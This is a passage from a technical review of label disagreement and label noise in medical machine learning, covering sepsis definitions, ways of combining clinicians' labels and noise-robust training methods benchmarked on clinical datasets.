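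Heatmaps, which show the parts of a film that most affected a prediction, don't settle the question. *CheXpedition* (2020) cites them as evidence that CheXpert models had learned disease rather than confounders. But in Chapagai and colleagues' data, the heatmaps for wrong flags were usually as anatomically plausible as those for correct flags.

The effects of differences in patients and differences in labels are also hard to separate in principle. A faint shadow is more likely to be pneumonia in a feverish intensive-care patient than in a healthy outpatient. Two hospitals can therefore correctly give identical films different labels, because their clinicians know things about the patients that the films don't show.

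### Sepsis under rival definitions

Hospital records allow a cleaner test because researchers can relabel every patient by computer. Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to infection, and no single test confirms it. The Sepsis-3 definition requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in SOFA, a score of organ failure. Researchers usually infer the suspected infection from antibiotics and a blood culture.

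Researchers can apply the same definition of sepsis differently. Rockenschaub and colleagues counted an infection only if the patient received antibiotics continuously for three days (or until death). They found far less sepsis than another group, which had reported rates of up to 37% in the same Swiss database.

Sepsis-3 also doesn't specify when sepsis begins. In *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) dated its onset in MIMIC-III in three ways: at the organ failure, at the suspicion of infection, or at whichever came first. They trained three types of model on each version. A neural network had AUROCs of 0.805, 0.856 and 0.793, and a model built from decision trees had 0.832, 0.869 and 0.829. Across all the models, changing the definition moved AUROC by up to 6 points, while changing the model moved it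 by 1 to 5 points.

Most of the neural network's difference came from which patients were included. The team excluded anyone who became septic within four hours of admission, so each rule for dating sepsis onset excluded different people. After they applied the strictest exclusions to all three versions, the gap between the best and worst scores shrank from 0.063 to 0.012 for the neural network and from 0.040 to 0.022 for the tree model.

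Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, kept the patients and the model fixed and scored the model against three definitions of sepsis. They ran a widely sold model, trained on local data with Sepsis-3 labels, on 198,494 visits to one group of hospitals around Boston.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC relative to chance |
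|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 | 8 times |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 | 13 times |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 | 6 times |

The gap of 0.09 in AUROC is about as large as the loss when Zech's pneumonia model moved from Mount Sinai to NIH, even though this model wasn't moved to a new hospital. Each definition also sets the moment when sepsis starts, and only earlier predictions count, so the scores aren't computed on exactly the same predictions. The model did best on a definition it wasn't trained on, so a change of definition can also make a model look better.

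A model may score lower simply because the labels it is tested against make the task harder. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* attributes the higher pooled scores of models tested on billing codes partly to the codes marking a later, more settled diagnosis. A wider definition of sepsis gives a model more cases to learn from, but according to *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, the added cases may be milder and harder to tell from other patients.

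### Separating the two explanations

The most informative experiment is to have hospital A's readers label hospital B's cases under A's rules. Suppose a model scores 0.90 at A, 0.75 at B against B's labels, and 0.86 at B against labels from A's readers. Then 0.04 of the loss comes from B's patients and equipment, and 0.11 comes from B's labels. In the 1,000-film example, relabelling would return the model's score to 1.00, but it would not help if the model had relied on A's metal tokens.

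A's readers need the clinical information they would have had at their own hospital, or the new labels will follow a third rule. A's team also needs to read some of B's films twice, because disagreement among its readers will lower the score regardless of any difference in labeling convention between the hospitals.

The opposite experiment keeps the labels and changes the images. In *CheXternal*, Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2021) tested eight CheXpert-trained models on smartphone photos of Stanford X-rays displayed on a computer screen. The average Matthews correlation coefficient fell from 0.570 on the original films to 0.534 on the photos. Since the patients and labels were the same, the change in images caused all of this loss.

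They then tested the models on 420 NIH films with new labels from radiologists. The average score was 0.578, so the move caused no overall loss. This result is expected if label differences explain failures at new hospitals, but the team didn't also score the models against the original NIH labels, so the size of the label effect is unknown. Scores on some individual findings changed a lot, with cardiomegaly falling from 0.643 to 0.517 and consolidation rising from 0.336 to 0.551. The scores of separate radiologists moved in the same directions on both findings, which suggests that the films or their reference labels differed in difficulty.

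The Jerusalem eye study comes closest to the full design. Differences in grading probably explain little of its network's drop in performance in Houston, but both teams of graders followed the same published definition. Definitions of pneumonia vary more, and none of these X-ray studies had the source hospital's readers relabel the new hospital's films.

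## How should several clinicians' labels be combined?

Radiologists who read the same film can disagree, but most training algorithms expect one label per case. Developers of AI devices for eye images have no common way of settling such disagreements. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 datasets used to evaluate these devices. Of these, 17% had one grader, 26% had two and 25% had three or more, while the number for the rest was not reported. When graders disagreed, some teams took a vote, some discussed the case until everyone agreed, and others let a senior clinician decide.

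### Majority vote

Suppose that three readers each give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question with probability *e*, independently of each other. Their majority vote is wrong when at least two of them are wrong, which has probability

3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³ = 3*e*² − 2*e*³.

| Error rate of each reader | Vote of three | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |

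Voting helps much less when readers misread the same cases. In the earlier example, each reader gets 125 misleading films wrong 80% of the time. One reader mislabels 100 of them, and three readers voting mislabel 112. If there are instead 250 hard films that each reader gets wrong 40% of the time, one reader mislabels 100 and three readers voting mislabel 88. Voting reduces errors only on films that a typical reader gets right more than half the time. Among the German dermatologists, votes of about 21 people still mislabelled 34% of the lesions.

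Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared individual specialists' grades with their majority vote on photographs of the retina. Three retina specialists graded each photograph for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, and then discussed every photograph on which they disagreed. Measured against the grades after discussion, each specialist missed between 18% and 26% of the cases that were moderate or worse, while their majority vote missed 11.9%.

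Independent errors at those rates would make the vote miss 11% to 13%, so the specialists' errors look independent. But the specialists discussed only the photographs they disagreed on. If all three gave a photograph the same wrong grade, that grade became the reference standard, and the study could not count it as an error.

### Estimating each reader's error rate

A vote gives a careless reader as much weight as a careful one. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates both each reader's reliability and the true labels from the readers' answers alone. It works because a reader who often disagrees with the others is probably making more mistakes.

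Suppose that readers A, B and C have each read 200 films, and that half of the films show pneumonia. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that each reader misses pneumonia as often as they raise a false alarm. All three agree on 107 films. C is alone in disagreeing on 47, B on 29 and A on 17. The method then goes through these steps:

1. Treat the majority vote as the truth. A disagrees with it on 17 of 200 films, so A's error rate is 8.5%. B's is 14.5% and C's is 23.5%.
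2. Use the error rates to work out how likely each answer is. When A disagrees with the other two, either A is right and both others are wrong (0.915 × 0.145 × 0.235 = 0.031) or A is wrong and both others are right (0.085 × 0.855 × 0.765 = 0.056). The chance that A is right is 0.031 / (0.031 + 0.056), or 36%.
3. Recalculate the error rates with these probabilities in place of the vote. They become 8.9% for A, 16.9% for B and 27.8% for C.
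4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The error rates settle at 5%, 20% and 30%. With those rates, A is right 67% of the time when disagreeing with both of the others, so the method chooses A's label over the majority's on those 17 films. The counts in this example come from readers with exactly those error rates, so the method has recovered the rates without using any true diagnoses. The new labels always match A's here, so they would be wrong on 5% of the films, compared with 7.9% for the majority vote. The full version of the method estimates a miss rate and a false alarm rate for each reader, as well as the prevalence.

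The method assumes that readers err independently and that a reader's error rate is the same for easy and hard cases. If B and C trained in the same department and make the same mistakes, they will often agree, and the method will rate them as accurate and A as error-prone. It also needs several readings of at least some cases, because it estimates readers' error rates only by comparing their labels.

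Combining real clinicians' labels with a more elaborate method than averaging can improve accuracy very little. In *Who Said What*, by Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 54 ophthalmologists and trainees graded 126,522 retinal photographs, each usually reading only a small fraction of them. Two doctors gave the same photograph the same grade 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who graded a photograph twice gave the same grade 70.7% of the time. A network trained on the doctors' average opinion gave the wrong grade, out of five, to 23.83% of the test images. Training on labels from a later method related to Dawid and Skene's reduced the error to 23.74%, but slightly lowered the AUROC for detecting moderate or worse disease.

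### Discussing the disputed cases

In adjudication, readers first label each case alone and then discuss the ones on which they differ. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues, 2020) describes a remote version for retinal photographs. Three specialists took turns reviewing each disputed image, explaining their reasoning in a written thread and changing their label if the others had convinced them. Discussion of an image stopped when they agreed or after 15 reviews. They disagreed at first on 170 of 499 cases. The independent labels took 1,497 readings, and the discussions could have added up to 2,550 more, each slower than an ordinary reading because the specialist also had to write an explanation.

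Clinicians can adjudicate labels without meeting in person. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, panels using an online tool agreed with the baseline adjudication procedure at kappas of 0.92 to 0.96. Panels that also filled in a checklist of image features needed fewer rounds to agree.

Discussion does not resolve every disagreement between experts. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) studied this in sleep staging in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*. According to the University of Waterloo's summary, the study involved 36 experts and 4,543 adjudicated cases, and found that adjudication could significantly change measurements that matter for treatment but left some disputes unresolved.

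Krause and colleagues found that adjudication mostly made the grades more severe. Their journal article, *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards* (2018), also compares the adjudicated grades with a majority vote of three general ophthalmologists. The two differed on 193 photographs, about a tenth of the total. The most common reason (36%) was that the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. In another 20%, artefacts such as lens defects had misled them.

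When the team scored its model against a majority vote, sharper images made no clear difference to how well it detected mild disease. Against adjudicated grades, sharper images raised the AUROC from 0.930 to 0.986. The majority vote hid this improvement because the model was marked wrong when it found a tiny bulge that the voters had overlooked.

The team didn't adjudicate its training labels because doing so for more than 1.6 million images would have been too expensive. It adjudicated 3,737 images, or 0.22%, and used them only to choose settings such as the image size and the network design. The AUROC for moderate or worse disease rose from 0.934 to 0.986. This gain can't all be attributed to adjudication, because the new model also used sharper images and a larger training set.

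Adjudication can also create a new labelling convention. The three specialists initially drew the boundaries between grades differently, then settled on more precise definitions as they talked. All three said they had been more precise than they would be in everyday practice. Grades from such a panel are more consistent, but a model trained on them may appear to grade too severely at a hospital that uses the ordinary definitions.

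### Keeping the disagreement

A soft label records the share of readers who chose a diagnosis. If three of four radiologists see pneumonia, the label is 0.75, and the network learns to predict 0.75 instead of 1. Soft labels suit cases that have no single correct diagnosis.

With the usual loss function, training on the average of the readers' labels (a soft label) is equivalent to training on each reader's label in turn, so soft labels don't remove mistakes. Suppose a film clearly shows no pneumonia, but each reader has a 10% chance of mistakenly labelling it as pneumonia. A model trained on soft labels learns to predict 10% for such films, while one trained on the majority vote of three readers learns to predict 2.8%. The soft-label model predicts the share of readers who would diagnose pneumonia, which is not the same as the patient's risk of having it.

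The share is also hard to estimate from a few readers. If 70% of radiologists would call a film pneumonia, a panel of three estimates the share with a standard error of 26 percentage points. Sleep researchers sometimes have larger panels. *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity* (2023) uses 95 recordings, each scored by 6 to 12 people, and compares the software's probability for each sleep stage with the probabilities from the scorers.

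A single clinician can supply a soft label by stating how sure they are. *Learning classification models with soft-label information* describes models that learn from both an expert's yes-or-no label and the strength of the expert's opinion. Its clinical data are 377 patient records that three experts labelled for the risk of a dangerous immune reaction to the blood thinner heparin.

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Expert Uncertainty Guided Generalized Label Smoothing for Medical Noisy Label Learning*, infer confidence from words radiologists have already written. They convert phrases such as "probable" and "cannot be excluded" into a seven-point score, from −3 (definitely absent) to 3 (definitely present), and then convert the score into a training target.

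| Score | Target for "present" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1.125 |

The dataset has about 340,000 chest X-rays, and the team reports better results than earlier methods for noisy medical labels. But each report reflects one radiologist's opinion, so the method can't detect a confident mistake and may even make it worse. A target above 1, which isn't a probability, rewards the network for pushing its prediction as close to 100% as possible. That could damage calibration, since radiologists who sound certain are sometimes wrong.

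### Modelling each reader

The methods described so far combine the labels before or during training and then discard the record of who gave them. *Learning Classification Models from Multiple Experts* (Valizadegan, Nguyen and Hauskrecht, 2013) offers an alternative. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Cost-effective labeling of data*, it models the different sources of disagreement and produces both a model of each expert and a consensus model of the view the group converges on.

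Guan and colleagues did something similar with a neural network in which one shared body processes the photograph and feeds 31 outputs. Thirty outputs each predict the grade that one particular doctor would give, and the last covers all the doctors who had graded fewer than 1,000 images. If a doctor hasn't graded a photograph, training skips that doctor's output. For a new patient, the network averages all 31 predictions.

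This reduced the error from 23.83% to 21.86%. The team then froze the network and learned how much weight to give each simulated doctor, which reduced the error to 20.58%. These figures are averages over ten runs. Letting the weights depend on the photograph didn't help. The baseline had learned from the doctors' average opinion, so these are improvements over soft labels, not over a majority vote.

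The gain was smaller for the most important screening decision, whether to refer the patient. AUROC for moderate or worse disease rose from 0.9711 to 0.9745. Training on all five grades instead of "refer" or "don't refer" had already raised it from 0.9558 to 0.9711, a gain more than four times as large.

An average of simulated doctors still contains any mistake that most of them make. Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, try to separate the true diagnosis from the readers' errors. Their network predicts the true diagnosis, and a table of each reader's error rates converts that prediction into the label the reader would probably give. Training adjusts the network and the tables together to make the predicted labels match the ones the readers gave.

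The labels alone don't determine the tables. Suppose a reader says "pneumonia" for 80% of the films that clearly show it and "no pneumonia" for 80% of the films that clearly don't. Several explanations fit equally well:

| Explanation | Network's prediction for clear pneumonia | Reader's accuracy on each class | Sum of accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader makes mistakes | 100% | 80% | 1.6 |
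| The network is unsure | 80% | 100% | 2.0 |
| The network has the classes backwards | 0% | 20% | 0.4 |

Tanno and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the sum of the accuracies in each reader's table (the table's trace). The penalty favours solutions in which a reader is mistaken over those in which the network is unsure. On its own it would favour the backwards network even more, so training starts from tables in which every reader is perfect. They prove that the smallest sum gives the correct tables under two conditions. The network and tables together must match the readers' labels exactly, and the readers must, on average, use each label more often for cases of that class than for cases of any other class.

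They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of everyday photographs in ten classes, with four simulated readers who were right 45% of the time on average. One of the four systematically confused the names of the classes.

| Method | Accuracy, all four readers label each image | Accuracy, one reader labels each image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (majority vote where there are four labels) | 52.3% | 36.0% |
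| Guan's weighted network | 60.1% | 58.0% |
| Reader tables estimated by a method like Dawid and Skene's | 70.5% | 53.4% |
| Tanno's method without the penalty | 80.3% | 76.3% |
| Tanno's method | 81.2% | 77.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the reader tables, and the penalty added only about one percentage point. The advantage over a majority vote would probably be much smaller with real clinicians, who are rarely as bad as these simulated readers.

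The team's medical test was to recognise which of six standard views each of 240,000 heart ultrasound images showed. Six sonographers and two non-experts supplied the training labels. The method was more accurate than its rivals and correctly identified the two non-experts as the least reliable. But the dataset included only images on which three senior sonographers agreed, which excluded the images most likely to cause disagreement.

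Tanno and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one true label per image and errors that don't depend on the image. Both assumptions are doubtful for diagnosis. If a faint shadow really has an 80% chance of being pneumonia, the penalty pushes the method to attribute the uncertainty to reader error and make the network too confident.

### Six pathologists and their neighbouring cases

*RaLMPH* (Hong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) allows a reader's reliability to vary from case to case. Six pathologists each read 698 slides of colon tissue and divided their confidence among seven diagnoses. When they agree on a slide, the method mostly keeps their average opinion. When they disagree, it finds the pathologists whose opinions on similar slides were closest to the group's. It then gives those pathologists' opinions on the similar slides more weight in the new label.

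The team tested the new labels on another 684 slides, for which the experts had agreed on a diagnosis. They used two types of network, TransMIL and DTFD.

| Labels | TransMIL accuracy | TransMIL AUROC | DTFD accuracy | DTFD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.616 | 0.920 | 0.665 | 0.904 |
| Soft labels | 0.619 | 0.933 | 0.697 | 0.913 |
| Ensemble (slower with more pathologists) | 0.617 | 0.935 | 0.680 | 0.923 |
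| RaLMPH | 0.627 | 0.941 | 0.718 | 0.913 |

RaLMPH beat the majority vote in every column, but it beat soft labels by only 0.01 to 0.02 in accuracy. The reported spread around the accuracies in the table is 0.012 to 0.042, and the paper doesn't mark any gain on these slides as statistically significant. It marks some gains as significant on two public datasets, where the readers were simulated. The simulation made each reader's skill vary between groups of similar slides, which is the kind of variation RaLMPH is designed to exploit.

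More complicated methods can easily do worse than a majority vote. The team also tested five published methods for combining labels. All five were less accurate than the majority vote with TransMIL, and three were less accurate with DTFD. One method, which estimates each reader's ability from the labels as Dawid and Skene's method does, performed much worse when the team reduced the number of pathologists.

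RaLMPH also has the main weakness of voting. It rates pathologists by how closely they agree with the group on similar slides, so a pathologist who alone recognises a difficult lesion will get a low rating on the slides where the others are wrong.

### Training for the least favourable reader

*Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of plausible patient populations and a list of plausible readers, without trying to find out which reader is right. Each combination of a population and a reader is a setting in which the model may have to work, and training minimises the error in the worst one.

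Disagreement between readers sets a theoretical limit on what any training method can guarantee. Suppose two readers disagree on 20% of cases and nobody knows which of them the new hospital will follow. On each disputed case, any answer that agrees with one reader contradicts the other. In the worst case, no method can guarantee an excess error below 10%, half the disagreement rate, however much data it has. The disagreement rate is easy to measure. With ten readers, about 375 cases are enough to estimate the largest disagreement between any two of them to within 10 percentage points.

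The theory also explains how moving a model to a new setting can make a disagreement between readers matter more. Suppose that two readers always agree on clear films and disagree on half of the faint ones. If 10% of hospital A's films are faint, the readers disagree on 5% of films there. If 40% of hospital B's films are faint, they disagree on 20%. Even though the readers judge films the same way at both hospitals, the choice of reader affects four times the share of labels at hospital B.

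Training for the worst case can help or hurt, depending on why a reader disagrees. Venkatesh and colleagues argue that it protects rare findings that only a few expert radiologists notice and that a majority vote would erase. But the reader whose labels the model fits worst may just be the most careless, and training would then focus on reproducing noise. Their experiments use synthetic data and test the theory's bounds, so they don't show whether this training works better than a majority vote.

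### One reading of many cases, or several of fewer?

A hospital that can pay for 3,000 readings could have 3,000 films read once, or 1,000 films read three times and labelled by majority vote. If the errors are independent and the classes are balanced, the (1 − 2*r*)² rule from the flipping experiments, where *r* is the share of wrong labels, gives the following equivalent numbers of correctly labelled films for the two options.

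| Error rate of each reader | 3,000 films read once | 1,000 films read three times |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,920 | 891 |
| 20% | 1,080 | 627 |
| 30% | 480 | 323 |

Reading more films once is better in every row. Guan and colleagues tested a similar calculation on handwritten digits. They made 80% of the labels wrong at random and predicted from information theory that 60,000 such labels would be as useful as about 1,148 correct ones. In practice, about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results.

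The table assumes that extra films are free. If each reader is wrong 10% of the time, three readings per film become the better choice once obtaining a film costs more than about four readings. At a 20% error rate, the break-even point is 1.7 readings. The third reading can change the vote only when the first two disagree. If the hospital asks for it only then, each film takes 2.2 to 2.3 readings on average, and the break-even points fall to about 2.0 and 0.8 readings. Repeated readings therefore suit expensive scans and rare diseases, where there may be no more cases to buy.

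One reader's habits don't average out. It is better to distribute the films at random among many readers and have some films read by several of them, so that developers can estimate each reader's error rates. Methods that use tables of these rates lose less accuracy when there are fewer labels per film. In Tanno's simulation, going from four labels per image to one lowered accuracy by 16 points for the ordinary network and by less than 4 for the network with these tables.

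The small set of cases used to choose a model's settings needs more accurate labels than the training set, because errors there can lead developers to choose the wrong model. Dividing the budget as Krause and colleagues did, with cheap labels for training and adjudication for 0.22% of the images, is a sensible starting point for other hospitals.

### Tests where none of the readers work

Combining labels can't remove a convention that all the readers share, so a combining method is best tested at a hospital that supplied neither the readers nor the training cases. The Glasgow consultants' selective vote was tested this way in Bern, though that test had the scoring problems already described.

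Guan and colleagues came fairly close. They removed from training the grades given by doctors who had also graded test images, so the network could not score better by imitating them. About half of the 3,547 test images came from Messidor-2, a public collection that supplied no training images. However, they report one score for all the test images, so the size of the gain on the outside collection is unknown. The same three specialists graded both halves, so the test didn't include a change of labelling convention.

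Hong's pathologists and Tanno's sonographers supplied both the training labels and the reference standard for their studies, although Tanno's team kept the senior sonographers out of the training group. Neither study includes a test at another hospital.

Tanno's design may make it possible to adapt a model with few new labels, although the team didn't test this. Because the network keeps its estimate of the diagnosis separate from the readers' tables, Hospital B could leave the network unchanged and estimate a new table from a few hundred films labelled by its own readers. This would help if B's readers differ from A's only in diagnosing pneumonia less often. It would fail if they call a faint haze pneumonia and a shadow at the base of the lung something else, because a reader's table treats all films with the same true diagnosis alike.

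## Which training methods hold up against wrong labels?

When several clinicians have read the same cases, developers can estimate each reader's error rate by comparing the readings. But most clinical datasets have only one label per patient, so a training method must spot the wrong labels, or limit their effect, using only the label and the patient's data. Researchers developed most such methods on everyday photographs. When Ma and colleagues tried ten of them on real clinical labels, none did better on average than ordinary training that stopped at a sensible time.

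Many of these methods work through the loss, the number that training minimises. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. It is 0.05 when *p* is 95% and 4.6 when *p* is 1%. A wrong label tends to get a low probability, and so a large loss, until the network memorises it.

### Correcting the loss with a flip table

A flip table lists the chance of each possible label for each true diagnosis. For pneumonia, the table depends only on the miss rate *m* and the false alarm rate *f*. A developer who knows both can build a corrected loss that equals, on average, the loss computed from the true diagnoses.

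Let ℓ₁ be the ordinary loss for the label "pneumonia" and ℓ₀ the ordinary loss for "no pneumonia", and let *L*₁ and *L*₀ be the corrected versions. A patient with pneumonia gets the right label with probability 1 − *m* and the wrong one with probability *m*. The corrected loss should average ℓ₁ for such patients and ℓ₀ for the others:

(1 − *m*)*L*₁ + *m* *L*₀ = ℓ₁

*f* *L*₁ + (1 − *f*)*L*₀ = ℓ₀

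Solving the two equations gives

*L*₁ = [(1 − *f*)ℓ₁ − *m* ℓ₀] / (1 − *m* − *f*)

*L*₀ = [(1 − *m*)ℓ₀ − *f* ℓ₁] / (1 − *m* − *f*)

For example, hospital A's cautious clinicians miss 30% of pneumonias and wrongly diagnose pneumonia in 2% of other patients, and the network gives one film an 80% chance of pneumonia.

| Recorded label | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.22 | −0.39 |
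| No pneumonia | 1.61 | 1.65 |

If the patient really has pneumonia, the corrected loss averages 0.7 × (−0.39) + 0.3 × 1.65 = 0.22, the same as the ordinary loss with a correct label. But *L*₁ can go negative and keeps falling without limit as the prediction approaches 100%, so a large network can lower its total loss by memorising labels. A common alternative keeps the ordinary loss and passes the prediction through the flip table, as Tanno's network does with each reader's table. A predicted 80% chance of pneumonia becomes a 56% chance of the label "pneumonia" (0.02 + 0.68 × 0.80), which training compares with the recorded label.

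Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise*, tested the corrected loss on five clinical datasets. They deleted 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive labels and trained logistic regression and neural networks with and without the correction. On a mortality dataset of 20,334 patients with 40% of positive labels deleted, logistic regression misclassified 33.2% of the training patients without the correction and 19.4% with it. The 19.4% error rate is about as good as the result with only 5% deleted.

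Much of this gain probably comes from moving the cut-off. About half of the patients were positive. With 40% of positive labels missing, a model learns about 0.6 times the true risk, so at a 50% cut-off it flags only patients whose true risk is above 83%. Lowering the cut-off to 30% should therefore fix most of the problem without changing the training.

The researchers also knew the flip table, because they had created the errors. A hospital has to estimate it. One way is to use anchor points, cases whose true diagnosis is certain. If a model trained on the noisy labels predicts a 70% chance of the label "pneumonia" for films that certainly show pneumonia, then *m* is 30%. Few datasets have known anchor points, so T-Revision and VolMinNet, two of the methods that Ma and colleagues tested, estimate the table without them. VolMinNet trains the network and the table together and looks for the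 tightest table that still fits the labels. Its estimates got much worse once more than half of the labels were wrong.

A single table also assumes that all patients with the same true diagnosis have the same risk of a wrong label. The German dermatologists' errors did not fit that assumption, since a network could predict many of the errors from the photograph.

### Noise-tolerant losses

Other methods change the loss so that a label has less influence when the network assigns it a very low probability. Symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) adds a second term with the prediction and label swapped, −Σ *p*(*k*) log *q*(*k*), where *p*(*k*) is the predicted probability of class *k* and *q*(*k*) is 1 for the recorded label and 0 for the others. Since log 0 is negative infinity, programmers replace it with a fixed number such as −4. The term then equals 4(1 − *p*(*y*)), where *y* is the recorded label,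 so it can't exceed 4.

The strength with which each term pushes the network towards the label depends on *p*. If the network gives the label a 50% chance, the ordinary term has a strength of 0.5 and the reversed term 1.0. If the label has only a 1% chance, perhaps because it is wrong, the strengths are 0.99 and 0.04. The reversed term therefore mostly affects what the network learns from cases on which it is undecided. With the reversed term alone, the network learns difficult classes too slowly, so SCE keeps the ordinary term as well. As a result, SCE slows the memorisation of wrong labels but doesn't prevent it.

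### Selecting low-loss cases

Co-teaching trains two networks at once and uses their losses to filter out cases that are probably mislabeled, since wrong labels mostly have high losses early in training. In every batch, each network picks the cases with the lowest loss and passes them to the other to train on. If 20% of the labels are wrong, each passes on 80% of the batch. The networks start from different random weights and make somewhat different mistakes, so neither keeps reinforcing its own. The developer has to set the share of cases to drop, but for real diagnoses nobody knows what share of the labels is wrong.

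DivideMix avoids this by fitting two bell curves to the losses, one for the probably correct labels and one for the probably wrong ones. It then discards the suspect labels and treats those images as unlabelled, using the network's own predictions as provisional labels. DISC similarly uses a confidence threshold for each image, which changes during training, to sort images into a clean set, a hard set, and a "purified" set whose labels it replaces.

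### LNMBench on simulated errors

LNMBench, a comparison by Ma and colleagues, covers ten methods and ordinary training on seven datasets, with symmetric label flips, simulated errors meant to depend on the image, and real clinical errors. They trained a 50-layer network three times for each condition and reported three accuracies. The first is from the best epoch, which can only be identified with clean test labels. The second, which is more realistic, is from the epoch that scores best on validation images with noisy labels. The third is the average over the last five epochs.

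On PathMNIST, a dataset of nine tissue types, with 50% symmetric label flips, ordinary training reached 93.8% at its best epoch but fell to 52.3% by the end. Co-teaching ended at 82.8%, which looks like a large advantage.

| Method | 50% symmetric: chosen epoch | 50% symmetric: end | 50% image-dependent: chosen epoch | 50% image-dependent: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.0% | 52.3% | 76.3% | 56.5% |
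| VolMinNet | 92.8% | 56.9% | 72.2% | 54.0% |
| SCE | 94.3% | 58.8% | 90.4% | 56.2% |
| Co-teaching | 87.7% | 82.8% | 89.6% | 86.5% |
| DivideMix | 90.2% | 91.3% | 88.4% | 82.4% |

With symmetric flips, Co-teaching loses its advantage over ordinary training when the developer stops training at the epoch chosen on the noisy validation set, and ordinary training wins by 5 points. The noisy set still shows when to stop because random errors lower every epoch's validation score in much the same way.

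Stopping early isn't enough for image-dependent errors, which replace the right label with a class that resembles it. At a 50% error rate, the wrong label can become as common as the right one, and SCE and Co-teaching scored 13 to 14 points higher than ordinary training. But 50% is far above the error rates that clinicians' kappas suggest. With 20% image-dependent errors, ordinary training scored 93.4% at the chosen epoch, SCE 95.1% and Co-teaching 90.3%. At 90%, every method collapsed, as expected, because with nine classes the right label stops being the most common one at an error rate of 89%.

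Small differences in these results are not very reliable, because in a few places the accuracy at the chosen epoch is higher than at the best epoch. That is impossible if both come from the same runs.

### LNMBench on real clinical errors

DRTiD is a set of 3,100 retinal photographs from community screening for diabetic retinopathy. Community health workers labeled the training images and an expert panel labeled the test images, both on a five-step scale from normal to proliferative disease (the most advanced stage, in which new blood vessels grow). The other two real datasets are Kaggle DR+, also for diabetic retinopathy, and CheXpert, restricted to films with exactly one of five findings. Each cell below gives accuracy at the chosen epoch, then at the end of training. The last column averages the three datasets.

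| Method | DRTiD | Kaggle DR+ | CheXpert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.4%, 46.4% | 67.2%, 65.6% | 34.3%, 37.1% | 53.6%, 49.7% |
| SCE | 55.1%, 56.0% | 65.5%, 65.9% | 38.2%, 40.5% | 52.9%, 54.1% |
| DivideMix | 52.7%, 41.1% | 67.4%, 54.0% | 33.6%, 21.2% | 51.2%, 38.8% |
| Co-teaching | 36.9%, 38.3% | 62.8%, 62.4% | 35.8%, 35.3% | 45.1%, 45.3% |
| DISC | 44.3%, 45.2% | 53.9%, 54.0% | 33.6%, 31.4% | 43.9%, 43.5% |

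At the end of training, SCE and CDR (a method that holds back the parameters that seem to be fitting wrong labels) did better than ordinary training on average, and the other eight methods did worse. Ma and colleagues rank the methods by these final scores. At the chosen epoch, ordinary training had the highest average, although its lead over SCE was too small to mean much. Its lead was clearer on DRTiD, at 59.4% to 55.1%. SCE's advantage is that its performance depends little on when training stops, which could help a hospital that has no labels to spare for validation.

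Co-teaching and DISC did badly whenever training stopped. Both had done well on image-dependent errors in PathMNIST, where the classes are nearly balanced.

### Why selection discards rare diseases

Discarding the examples with the highest loss can remove most of the correctly labelled cases of a rare disease. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 films show pneumonia and that 10% of all labels flip at random. Then 140 films are labelled "pneumonia", 45 of them correctly. A network that has learned almost nothing predicts a 14% chance of that label for every film, so the loss is 1.97 for films labelled "pneumonia" and 0.15 for the rest. If a method discards the 100 films with the highest loss, all 100 come from the 140, including about 32 of the 45 correctly labelled pneumonias. The network then has too few examples to learn the disease, so the loss on those examples stays high.

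Methods that select labels by their loss first train the network on every label, but this warm-up doesn't always protect rare classes. On a set of skin lesion images with 20% image-dependent label errors, Ma and colleagues found that Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled image of two rare classes early in training, and its accuracy on those classes was zero. Selection worked as intended in the common class, where correct labels had clearly lower losses than wrong ones.

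On DRTiD, Co-teaching failed completely on the two most severe grades, whose patients most need treatment. DISC classified normal eyes accurately but almost none of the eyes in the other four grades. Its overall accuracy of about 45% mostly reflects how many of the test eyes were normal. At a referral clinic with sicker patients, the model would score much worse.

A method can raise overall accuracy while doing worse on rare classes. Ma and colleagues made a version of PathMNIST in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. With 20% image-dependent label errors, Co-teaching had an overall accuracy of 90.2% at the chosen epoch, compared with 88.2% for ordinary training, but it did worse on the rare classes. CDR, which doesn't discard any images, beat ordinary training on every class in that test.

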